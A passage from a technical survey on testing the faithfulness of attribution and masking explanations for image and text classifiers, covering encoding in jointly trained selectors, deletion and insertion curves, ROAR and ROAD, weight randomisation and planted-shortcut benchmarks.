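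The selector has the whole photograph, so it can classify the animal itself. It can keep no pixels for a cat and one corner pixel for a dog. The predictor learns to predict "dog" when a pixel is visible, and its predictions are as accurate as the selector's. The average penalty is only 0.5λ, whereas a selector that picked out the animal's ears might keep 40 pixels, for a penalty of 40λ. Training therefore favours the one-pixel code, even if the corner pixel shows the same blue sky in both classes.

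Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). If the image fully determines the class, and there are no more classes than pixels, joint training with a penalty on the number of pixels kept does best by keeping at most one. In their experiments, L2X, a published method of this type, kept a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits.

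Jethani and colleagues detect such codes by training a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being kept. Because these masks are random, the evaluator cannot learn any link between a mask's shape and the class. It identified only 11.4% of the digits from L2X's single pixels, close to guessing. On a set of chest X-rays in which about half showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator.

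Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, a heart scan might be the best guide to their risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray might be more useful. The selector can use the troponin value to choose between the scan and the X-ray without selecting troponin itself. On three artificial datasets with such a feature, three jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. Training the predictor on random masks instead raised this to 100%.

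The classifier can't learn to read the class from the shape of Fong and Vedaldi's masks, because it never trains on them. But a new network trained on masked images to evaluate the masks can learn to do this. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that the shape of the mask alone significantly distorts the scores from such evaluations for popular attribution methods. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the problem by choosing masks independently of both the image and its class, so the masks contain no information about the class.

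Even the random-mask evaluator can reach high accuracy on tokens that the model may not rely on. On a dataset of film reviews, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* selected the ten tokens in each review most strongly associated with the label the model had predicted. The selection used nothing else from the model, yet the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy. If a review contains both "superb" and "dull", showing only the word that fits the prediction reveals the prediction through that word's meaning. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define encoding more generally, as predictive power that the selected values do not account for. They also report encoding in explanations generated by a language model.

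The training experiment by Carter and colleagues is open to the same objection. They searched for pixels that supported the original network's predicted class, not the correct one, so that the selection would not reveal the right answer for images the network had misclassified. But the selection may still reveal the prediction, which is right more than 90% of the time. The results for different pairs of networks suggest that it does:

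| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| None (full images) | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |

The accuracy depends mainly on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which network learned from them. A ResNet20 is more accurate with 5% of the pixels, chosen by a ResNet18, than with the whole image. Removing pixels adds no information about the image, so the gain must come from the ResNet18's choice. Carter and colleagues treat the table as evidence that the pixels contain signals any architecture can use. The table shows at least as clearly that a new network can recover the first network's prediction from the pixels the first network chose.

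### Misbehaviour or a real regularity?

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the network, which responds unreliably to inputs unlike its training data, while Carter and colleagues attribute it to regularities in the data that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Comparing separately trained networks can help to decide between these explanations. A quirk of one network should have little effect on another, whereas a regularity in the data should affect both. If the regularity extends beyond one dataset, it should also help networks trained on other datasets.

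In text, the evidence partly supports the view that networks are responding to a real regularity. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI inputs to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Because they had taken fifty inputs from each of the three classes, a network that gave every short input the same label would have matched only a third of the predictions.

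Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, tested the explanations more directly. Reduced questions from networks trained with different seeds overlapped by 57.1% on average, compared with 13.8% for random cuts. SQuAD questions still shrank to 2.32 words for BERT despite its extensive pretraining, compared with 2.04 for an older network without such pretraining. BERT's confidence was higher on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

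They also gave the reduced questions to networks trained on other question-answering datasets. On average, these networks' performance was 46.6% of the way from their performance on randomly cut questions to that on full questions. This is good evidence that the remaining words are useful beyond one dataset, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that such networks do "nearly as well" on reduced questions. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned networks to give uncertain predictions on reduced questions, F1 on other datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points, with a margin of 1.1, though the effect varied a great deal between datasets. If the fine-tuning had removed only a flaw, performance should not have fallen.

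Part of this agreement may have a simpler explanation. The most common reduced SQuAD question, at 40%, was empty. In those cases the passage alone was enough to keep the answer, perhaps because it contained one phrase that people would obviously ask about. Words like "did" may then contribute very little. A tester can check this by running the network with an empty question before starting the search.

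In images, the evidence for a shared regularity is weaker. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but accuracy on the same pixels was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. These three figures are above the 10% expected from guessing, so the pixels contain some shared evidence, but most of their effect is specific to the network used to select them. Carter and colleagues conclude that different networks rely on different patterns. However, a search artefact would produce much the same results, because there are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, and some of them are bound to suit the peculiarities of a single network.

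Overconfidence does not explain everything either. When Carter and colleagues adjusted a ResNet18 so that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, the share of pixels needed for 99% confidence rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%. Training with a random fifth of the pixels missing also increased this share. For ResNet20, this training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 percentage points.

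The results for random pixels are the clearest sign of real regularities in the data, since a random mask contains no information about the class. But like Hooker and colleagues' retraining results, they are better evidence about the dataset than about what the original network used. None of these experiments shows that a network relied on "did", or on 51 particular pixels, when it had the full input.

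### Five checks, in order

The first two checks need only a few runs of the network, so it makes sense to do them before repeating a search.

1. **Change the replacement.** Apply the finished mask again with a different replacement. If the score falls sharply with grey but hardly at all with the average of the surrounding pixels, the grey patch or its edges probably caused the fall. Blur is less useful for this comparison, because it leaves colours in place.

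2. **Coarsen the mask.** Blur the mask, then apply a threshold that keeps the erased area about the same. A mask that depends on swirls or speckles fails this check, and the score returns most of the way to its original value. A sound mask over a wire fence can fail too, so thin objects need the last check instead.

3. **Rerun with new seeds.** Repeat the search with a different starting mask and a different way of breaking ties. Failure means that the selected region moves each time while the score stays equally good. The pixels that Carter and colleagues selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border, but when they broke ties at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. In a preservation test, the region can also move because the photograph contains several copies of the evidence, in which case erasing all the selected regions together should destroy the prediction. If a second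 copy of the network with a new training seed is available, the tester can apply the same mask to it as well. An effect that disappears, as it mostly did between the two ResNet18s, is specific to one network and says little about the data.

4. **Compare with random masks of equal size.** Moving the same shape to random positions keeps both the area and the length of the edges constant. The mask fails if the random versions lower the score about as much. Passing is weak evidence against a search artefact, because swirls that fool the network would also beat random masks.

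5. **Edit the input by hand.** Make an ordinary change to whatever the mask seems to identify, such as removing the pole from the photograph with an image editor. If the score hardly moves, the mask did not find what the network relied on. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask highlighted a spoon, which surprised them. They covered the spoon and the jar of sauce separately, and covering the spoon lowered the score more, so the mask passed. In text, a tester could replace "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the question about practice sites. If the network still gave the Broncos' site, it would be ignoring the team's name even in a complete and natural question.

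## Scoring masks and comparing methods

The five checks test one mask at a time. To compare methods over thousands of photographs or texts, researchers need a score a program can compute. Some scores track the network's output as a program erases the inputs the map ranks highest, and others compare the map with what people have marked. A method can do well on one kind of score and badly on another.

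### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two curves for scoring maps that rank every pixel. For the deletion curve, a program erases the pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and records the class probability after each step. For the insertion curve, it starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order. Each curve plots the class probability against the share of pixels erased or restored, and the score is the area under the curve. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

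Suppose a map divides a photograph of a dog into five equal regions and ranks them face, body, ball, grass, sky. With invented probabilities for "dog", the curves might be:

| Regions erased or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Insertion | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each step covers a fifth of the photograph, so it adds 0.2 times the average of the probabilities before and after it to the area under the curve. For deletion, the five averages are 0.65, 0.25, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025. They add up to 1.05, which gives an area of 0.21. For insertion, they are 0.30, 0.675, 0.825, 0.875 and 0.90, which add up to 3.575 and give an area of 0.715.

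The toy network shows what each score can miss. Add two parts, D and E, that the network ignores, and compare three rankings:

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D, E | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C, D, E, A, B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B, D, E | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The ranking C, D, E, A, B has the best possible deletion score, even though it puts two unused parts, D and E, ahead of A and B. Erasing C takes the output to 0, so the order of the other parts makes no difference. Insertion detects this mistake, but it gives C, A, B, D, E and A, C, B, D, E the same score, even though only C is indispensable.

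Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant value in their deletion test but start from a blurred photograph in their insertion test. They found that blurring a small region barely changes the score, because a good classifier can fill in the detail from the surroundings. For insertion, a constant background could mislead the classifier, since an oval patch on a blank canvas might look like a balloon. They also note that every method scored higher on insertion with blur, which is not evidence that blur makes a better test. Their deletion test is vulnerable to the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues later found in ResNet-50.

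The RISE paper's own method, also called RISE, makes a map by hiding parts of the photograph with thousands of soft random masks and giving each pixel the average class probability over the masks that kept it. The paper compares RISE with a sliding square, LIME and Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients.

| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
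|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better for ResNet50 and attribute this to its being the better classifier. Its insertion scores are better, but all four of its deletion scores are worse. A likely reason is that a more confident network starts from a higher probability, which adds area to both curves regardless of the map. We can therefore use these scores to compare maps of the same network, but not maps of different networks. Including a random ranking for each network would give a fairer reference point.

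The two curves also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It argues for deletion because the early steps of deletion test images close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the same argument. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the method the 2021 paper proposes, which scored lower than RISE on insertion. Across four networks, RISE scored between 0.439 and 0.546, and the better of the paper's two variants between 0.309 and 0.370. Reporting both curves avoids having to choose between them.

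### Agreement with people

Neither curve involves human judgement. DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, ERASER, includes human judgement but reports it separately from faithfulness. In its seven datasets, people marked the words or sentences that support each answer.

DeYoung and colleagues measure agreement with these human rationales in three ways. Suppose a person marks six words, a model selects four, and three words appear in both. The first measure divides the three shared words by the seven that either one chose, which gives 0.43, below the 0.5 needed to count as a match. The second is more forgiving and scores individual words. Three of the model's four words are correct, and it found three of the person's six, so the F1 is 0.6. The third is for methods that rank words instead of selecting them. It is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the words the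 person marked rank near the top.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure faithfulness without using the human marks. The results for three datasets show why scoring faithfulness separately matters. "Attention" ranks words by the network's attention weights. CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and e-SNLI is SNLI with human marks.

| Dataset | Ranking | Agreement (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
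|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| BoolQ | Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| CoS-E | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| CoS-E | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| CoS-E | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

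Attention matched the human marks better than LIME on five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all seven. On CoS-E, LIME matched the human marks less well than a random ranking but still found the words with the largest effect on the network. A tester using only the agreement with human marks would have chosen attention, the less faithful method.

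Low agreement can also result from incomplete annotations. People usually mark enough text to justify the answer, not everything that supports it, so a map scores lower if it highlights evidence they left out. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations for parts of some datasets to reduce this problem.

They report only agreement for models in which a selector network passes part of the text to a second network, because they regard such models as faithful by construction. But these models need a faithfulness test too. Although the second network depends only on the selected text, the selector can choose text that encodes its own answer, as in the one-pixel codes of Jethani and colleagues.

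### The pointing game

The pointing game is the usual measure of agreement with human annotations for images. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the object people have marked, and a method's score is the share of its maps that hit.

| Method | Images and network | Hits | Always pointing at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | Part of COCO, GoogLeNet | 37.5% | 27.9% |
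| Contrastive excitation backprop | Part of COCO, GoogLeNet | 51.0% | 27.9% |
| Fong and colleagues' masks | COCO, VGG16 | 51.5% | 27.8% |
| Fong and colleagues' masks | VOC, VGG16 | 88.0% | 69.6% |

COCO and VOC are collections of photographs with marked objects. Contrastive excitation backprop, which traces a class score back through the network, was the best method in the 2017 comparison. In the 2019 comparison, the highest VGG16 result on VOC was 88.0%. Much of the gap between that and 37.5% comes from the dataset, since pointing at the centre of every VOC photograph scores 69.6%. On COCO, the 2019 masks scored below Grad-CAM's 54.2%.

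A mask of 0s and 1s has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different areas and blurred the sum. They used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller. This choice is sensible for finding objects, but it relies on information about the objects rather than the network.

Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to be competitive, because a deletion test is meant to find the smallest important part or a misleading association, and neither has to be where the object is. For example, highlighting the spoon in their "chocolate sauce" photograph would count as a miss if the annotators had marked only the sauce, even though the score depended on the spoon. Petsiuk and colleagues give a similar example of a classifier that recognises cars by the road.

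Location and faithfulness can conflict even within one method. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) made signed maps for vision transformers from attention and gradients. The temperature setting controls how evenly attention is spread across the map. Raising it from 2 to 3 improved their faithfulness score on VOC from 0.463 to 0.490 but lowered the overlap with the marked objects from 0.370 to 0.206. They kept the temperature at 2. The pointing game can't establish that a network relies on the object, but it is useful if the tester already knows this, because a miss then indicates a fault in the map.

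### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), tries to prevent unfamiliar images from distorting the scores. It has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image, and replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
2. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
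3. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

A method scores better when accuracy falls faster. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of making maps on three datasets. For each dataset, they trained five new networks for every combination of method and removal level, or about 1,350 networks in total. They also tested a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

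Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backprop (a variant that discards negative gradients) did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages each method's maps over 15 noisy copies of the image, did not help either. But squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced rankings far better than the random one.

The main objection to ROAR is that it measures what a new network can learn, not what the original network used, so a correct map can score poorly. Suppose a map ranks the snow first for the network that recognises polar bears by the snow alone. Once the program erases the snow from every training image, new networks can learn to recognise the bears instead, so accuracy hardly falls. A map that wrongly ranks the bear first gets much the same score, because new networks can still use the snow. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing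 several removal levels to detect redundancy. That would reveal that snow and bear can replace each other, but not which one the original network relied on.

A large fall in accuracy is more informative. Hooker and colleagues argue that if new networks perform much worse without the erased pixels, the original network probably used those pixels.

ROAR also tends to reward smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10. Removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients, guided backprop or a third pixel-level method did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps removed the difference.

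*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* argues more generally that blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, since the blur uses neither the network nor the data. Blurring often improves the ROAR score anyway, so a better score does not prove that a map contains more information. The better score could still reflect a more accurate ranking, because blurring can average out noise without adding information. But a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that blurring gathers the erased pixels into solid blocks. Erasing a block removes more than erasing the same area in scattered pixels, because a new network can recover scattered pixels from neighbours of nearly the same colour.

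### ROAD: better filling instead of retraining

ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original network but changes how erased pixels are filled. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) traces the method to criticism of fixed replacement values. ROAD replaces each erased pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the erased area harder to recognise by its colour or outline. It then measures the network's accuracy on the filled images. Pixels can be erased in either order, most relevant first or least relevant first.

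*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* compared the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining, filling in removed pixels this way both times. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. The paper describes the order as almost always intact, which is fair for 0.94 but overstates the agreement at 0.84. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on through a list of eight changes every method's rank and still gives a correlation of 0.90.

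The differences between ROAD's ranking and the original ROAR ranking therefore come mostly from the filling and from removing the clue in the mask's shape, and much less from skipping the retraining. This makes ROAD the better default, since it takes far less computation and tests the network that the maps are supposed to explain. However, ROAD still favours smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the same association with blurriness in ROAD, probably because averaging the neighbours restores scattered pixels almost perfectly.

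### Four replacements on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested whether the choice of replacement for erased patches changes the ranking of methods. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. For each of 116 test scans, they erased patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the deletion curve with four replacements: black, white, the scan's own minimum intensity, and blocking attention to the erased patches. The black and white values were outside the range of any test scan.

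| Method | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (L1) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

All five methods use gradients, either alone or combined with attention weights. Their ranking changes only slightly with the replacement, although Poolpol and colleagues conclude that it depends strongly on it. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM hold the top two places in every column. They swap places between black and white and tie under blocked attention, always with overlapping confidence intervals. Overlap does not prove that they are equally good, and a scan-by-scan comparison would be more sensitive because every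 method was tested on the same scans. Grad-SAM and GMAR also swap places by tiny margins, and HiResCAM is always last of the five.

The study reports GMAR's score inconsistently, with its main results for blocked attention listing 0.445 instead of 0.412. If 0.445 is right, GMAR falls behind HiResCAM in the lower part of the ranking.

The replacement had a much larger effect on how far the methods outperformed a random ranking. The best method beat it by only 0.009 with black patches, compared with 0.077 with white, 0.153 with the scan's minimum and 0.176 with blocked attention. Black patches quickly destroyed the network's confidence even when they were placed at random, so a good map could do little better. Someone who tested only with black patches would have concluded that none of these maps was much use.

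The choice of curve made little difference among the top methods. Under blocked attention, Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.637, against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout) and Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions, but the intervals again overlapped.

Poolpol and colleagues also point out that many comparisons are unfair. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, but a plain attention map is the same for all classes, so it can't single out evidence for the predicted one. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline's 0.512 and worse than plain attention's 0.407. They suggest that part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from knowing the class. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients instead of only positive ones, which may explain some of the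 worsening.

The study covers only one network, with an accuracy of 57%, so the order of the methods may differ elsewhere. Its warning about fixed colours fits the earlier results on missing patches, but researchers still use them. Su and Luo, for example, rank methods for vision transformers by setting patches to zero, and their method leads the next best on ImageNet by 0.382 to 0.369. Blocking attention to the patches instead would show whether this small lead holds when they are removed differently.

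### When a method optimises its own score

In one experiment, Fong and Vedaldi drew a box around the region that each method highlighted, blurred the box, and recorded how far GoogLeNet's class probability fell. On average, their method needed the smallest boxes to suppress the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. This is unsurprising, because it was the only method in the comparison that searched for regions whose blurring lowers the score.

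One reply to this charge of circularity is that if the tester wants to know which small region destroys the prediction when blurred, the method that finds the smallest one has given the best answer, even though it was designed to search for it. Hase and colleagues defend direct search on similar grounds. But as with their word searches, the region found need not explain how the network processes the intact input.

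Another reply is to change something between searching for the mask and testing it. Fong and Vedaldi's boxes do this to some extent. A box keeps the mask's position but discards its fine pattern, so swirls in the mask cannot explain the result. Their transfer check changes the replacement, using noise and a constant colour. A method could still have an advantage because it used the same network, but that advantage would have to come from the region rather than a particular way of blurring it.

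A different score can also help, although related scores are not fully independent. Gu and colleagues' search optimised preservation, and it improved the insertion score but not the deletion score. A more independent test is to plant a feature that the network is certain to use, so that the tester knows the right answer.

The choice of settings can also make an evaluation circular. Su and Luo chose the temperature and the number of layers by comparing results on VOC, then reported the best of those results as their VOC score. Their scores on ImageNet and COCO are better evidence. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) builds the insertion and deletion scores into the training of the network itself. The explanations may then really be more faithful to the new network, but their higher scores are not evidence that the explanation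 method would work on a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't use erasure scores. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. An edge filter would fail, since it gives the same map whatever the weights are.

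Fong and colleagues applied the check to VGG16, randomising its layers one after another from last to first. Their masks changed visibly, whereas other researchers had found that some gradient-based methods produce much the same map regardless of the weights. Passing the check doesn't show that a method is accurate, because its map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region each time. Methods that learn a mask from the network's output are also very likely to pass, because randomising the weights changes the output that guides the search. The check is therefore useful for rejecting methods but not for ranking the ones that pass.

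### Equal scores, different explanations

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applied weight randomisation and a deletion test to networks that plan delivery routes. Each network chooses one stop at a time for 50 customers, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi altered the data of the customer that an importance map ranked highest and counted how often the network then chose a different stop. With gradient maps, the choice changed in 46% to 52% of the steps.

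Afifi ran the same test on networks with random weights. For the two designs that process the customers as a graph, the choice of stop changed in 12% and 14% of the steps, compared with 49% and 47% after training. For a simpler design based on attention, it changed in 27% of the steps before training and 47% after. He concludes that part of the simpler network's map comes from its architecture and not from training. That is possible, but an untrained network may have almost no preference between stops, so even a slight change can alter its choice. The log-probability of the chosen stop fell by only 0.01 on average in the untrained attention network, compared with 6.18 in the trained one. Comparing the maps before and after randomising the weights would be a more direct test.

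Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input) had nearly the same faithfulness scores but highlighted different kinds of information. Averaged over six networks, the share of changed choices differed by less than 0.02 between the methods. For the attention-based network, gradients gave about 60% of the importance to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients gave its largest share, over 40%, to delivery times. DeepLIFT put more weight on the state of the route so far. A dispatcher who asked why the network had chosen a stop could therefore get three different answers, depending on the method.

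Afifi describes the methods as equally faithful, but his deletion test cannot establish this, because it altered whole customers, whereas the methods differed on which features of the data mattered. Two methods that picked the same customer, one because of her demand and the other because of her delivery time, would get identical scores. The scores therefore show only that the methods are about equally good at finding influential customers. Testing which method identifies the right features would require altering capacity and demand, delivery times, and the state of the route separately, and measuring how often each change alters the network's choice.

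## Shortcuts the tests have found and missed

A faithfulness score ranks methods, but a tester usually wants to know something about one network, such as whether it relies on a shortcut. Fong and Vedaldi found that covering the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" photograph lowered GoogLeNet's score more than covering the jar. They suggested this was because ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures may contain more spoons than jars, which "appears to be true upon examining some images".

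The edit is direct evidence that GoogLeNet's score for this photograph depended more on the spoon's region than on the jar's. The paper's explanation for this is a conjecture, with no count to support it. Even a full count of spoons and jars in the chocolate sauce pictures would not confirm it, because training rewards a network for finding what separates one class from the others. Suppose that 60% of chocolate sauce pictures contain a spoon and 30% contain a jar, while 6% of all other pictures contain a spoon and 1% contain a jar. Spoons are ten times as common with chocolate sauce as elsewhere, but jars are thirty times as common, so the jar is the better clue despite being rarer. Covering the spoon may also have hidden some sauce. A tester could add a clean spoon to pictures of other foods and check whether the "chocolate sauce" score rises, or retrain the network without spoons in that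 class.

An edit can also be evidence against a map. In the truck photograph, contrastive excitation backprop highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability. Blurring a box based on the learned mask, which covered the truck's upper half, lowered the probability substantially. So the bumper wasn't keeping the probability high, though it could still have added to the truck's raw score if it added even more to the score of a rival class.

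### Eyes and feet

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks for animals seemed to cover faces more than feet, and they tested this on 3,558 ImageNet pictures from 76 classes. Using existing annotations of the visible eyes and feet, they averaged the mask over a 5-by-5 window around each marked point. A low value means the mask erased the point, so the part with the lower average is more important to the network.

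Eyes had the lower average in all 76 classes. If eyes and feet had been equally likely to come out lower in each class, the chance of this result would be 1 in 2⁷⁶. But the size of the difference varied widely. The average ratio of feet to eyes was 3.82 for tigers (25 pictures) but only 1.07 for bison (22 pictures), so the mask values for a bison's eyes and feet were nearly the same on average.

The result is well supported as a finding about the masks, but less so as a finding about the network. The search starts from a blurred disc in the centre of the picture, so a foot near the bottom edge starts out unblurred. The smoothness penalty also discourages small, isolated regions, which may make the mask less likely to blur feet. Blurring patches of equal size over the eyes and the feet, then comparing how much the class score drops, would test the hypothesis without either bias.

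### Planting a shortcut in text

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features a network relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by planting shortcuts in three text datasets. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each they added 20% more examples, in which new tokens determined the label whatever the rest of the text said. There were three kinds of shortcut:

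- **Single token:** one token gives the label.
- **Token in context:** a token gives the label only if a second token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two tokens gives the label.

Networks trained on these mixtures scored at least 99.7% on test sets where only the shortcut predicted the label, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. This confirms that the first group had learned the shortcut and that nothing else in the test texts would have been enough to predict the label.

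Bastings and colleagues then measured how many of the planted tokens each attribution method ranked at the top. LIME was the only erasure method they tested. These are averages over the three datasets, with the two kinds of two-token shortcut combined:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
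| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Bastings and colleagues recommend the size of the gradient for BERT, and the results in the table support this. But only LIME did reasonably well on both networks, so it is the safer choice for an architecture that nobody has tested this way. The results come from one training run per network, so small differences mean little.

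A score near 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method found one token and missed the other. On the toxicity comments, LIME scored 0.59 for BERT's token-in-context shortcut, and a reader would have had to read 77 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both. A tester who inserts only the token she found into new texts will see no change in the label, and she may drop a correct suspicion that the model uses a shortcut.

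LIME's results also depended on how it removed words. For BERT, it averaged 0.83 over all nine combinations when it replaced words with a token for unknown words, 0.78 with MASK and 0.76 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better than MASK because it had appeared in BERT's training on the task. For the LSTM, LIME scored 0.85 with both the unknown-word token and deletion.

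Planted tokens are easier to recognise than most real shortcuts because they appear nowhere in ordinary text. Bastings and colleagues cite a real case in which BERT learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Readers would easily interpret a highlighted rating, but they might struggle with a highlighted common word such as "the".

### Planted backgrounds and hospital tags

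In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in images by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. They compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The two erasure methods were LIME, which scored 0.59, and KernelSHAP, which estimates each region's average effect over many combinations of erased regions and scored 0.58. Eight of the other methods scored higher than both, the best at 0.70.

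A second comparison gave higher scores, from 0.78 for KernelSHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, with LIME at 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues treat the two comparisons as similar evidence that the maps reveal the shortcut. But VarGrad, which takes the variance of gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, scored only 0.075 on the first. The target in the second comparison also includes each method's own map of an empty background, so the score partly measures the consistency of a method's own maps. The first comparison is the better guide, and the erasure methods ranked in the lower half on it.

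*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. A network counted as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the shortcut's class. It counted as normal if it assigned fewer than 10% of them to that class.

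All four attribution methods in this experiment used gradients. They often highlighted the tag whether or not a network relied on it, so a tester who inferred reliance from a highlighted tag would often have been wrong. For dog photographs, the similarity between gradient maps and an ideal map of the tag was 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one.

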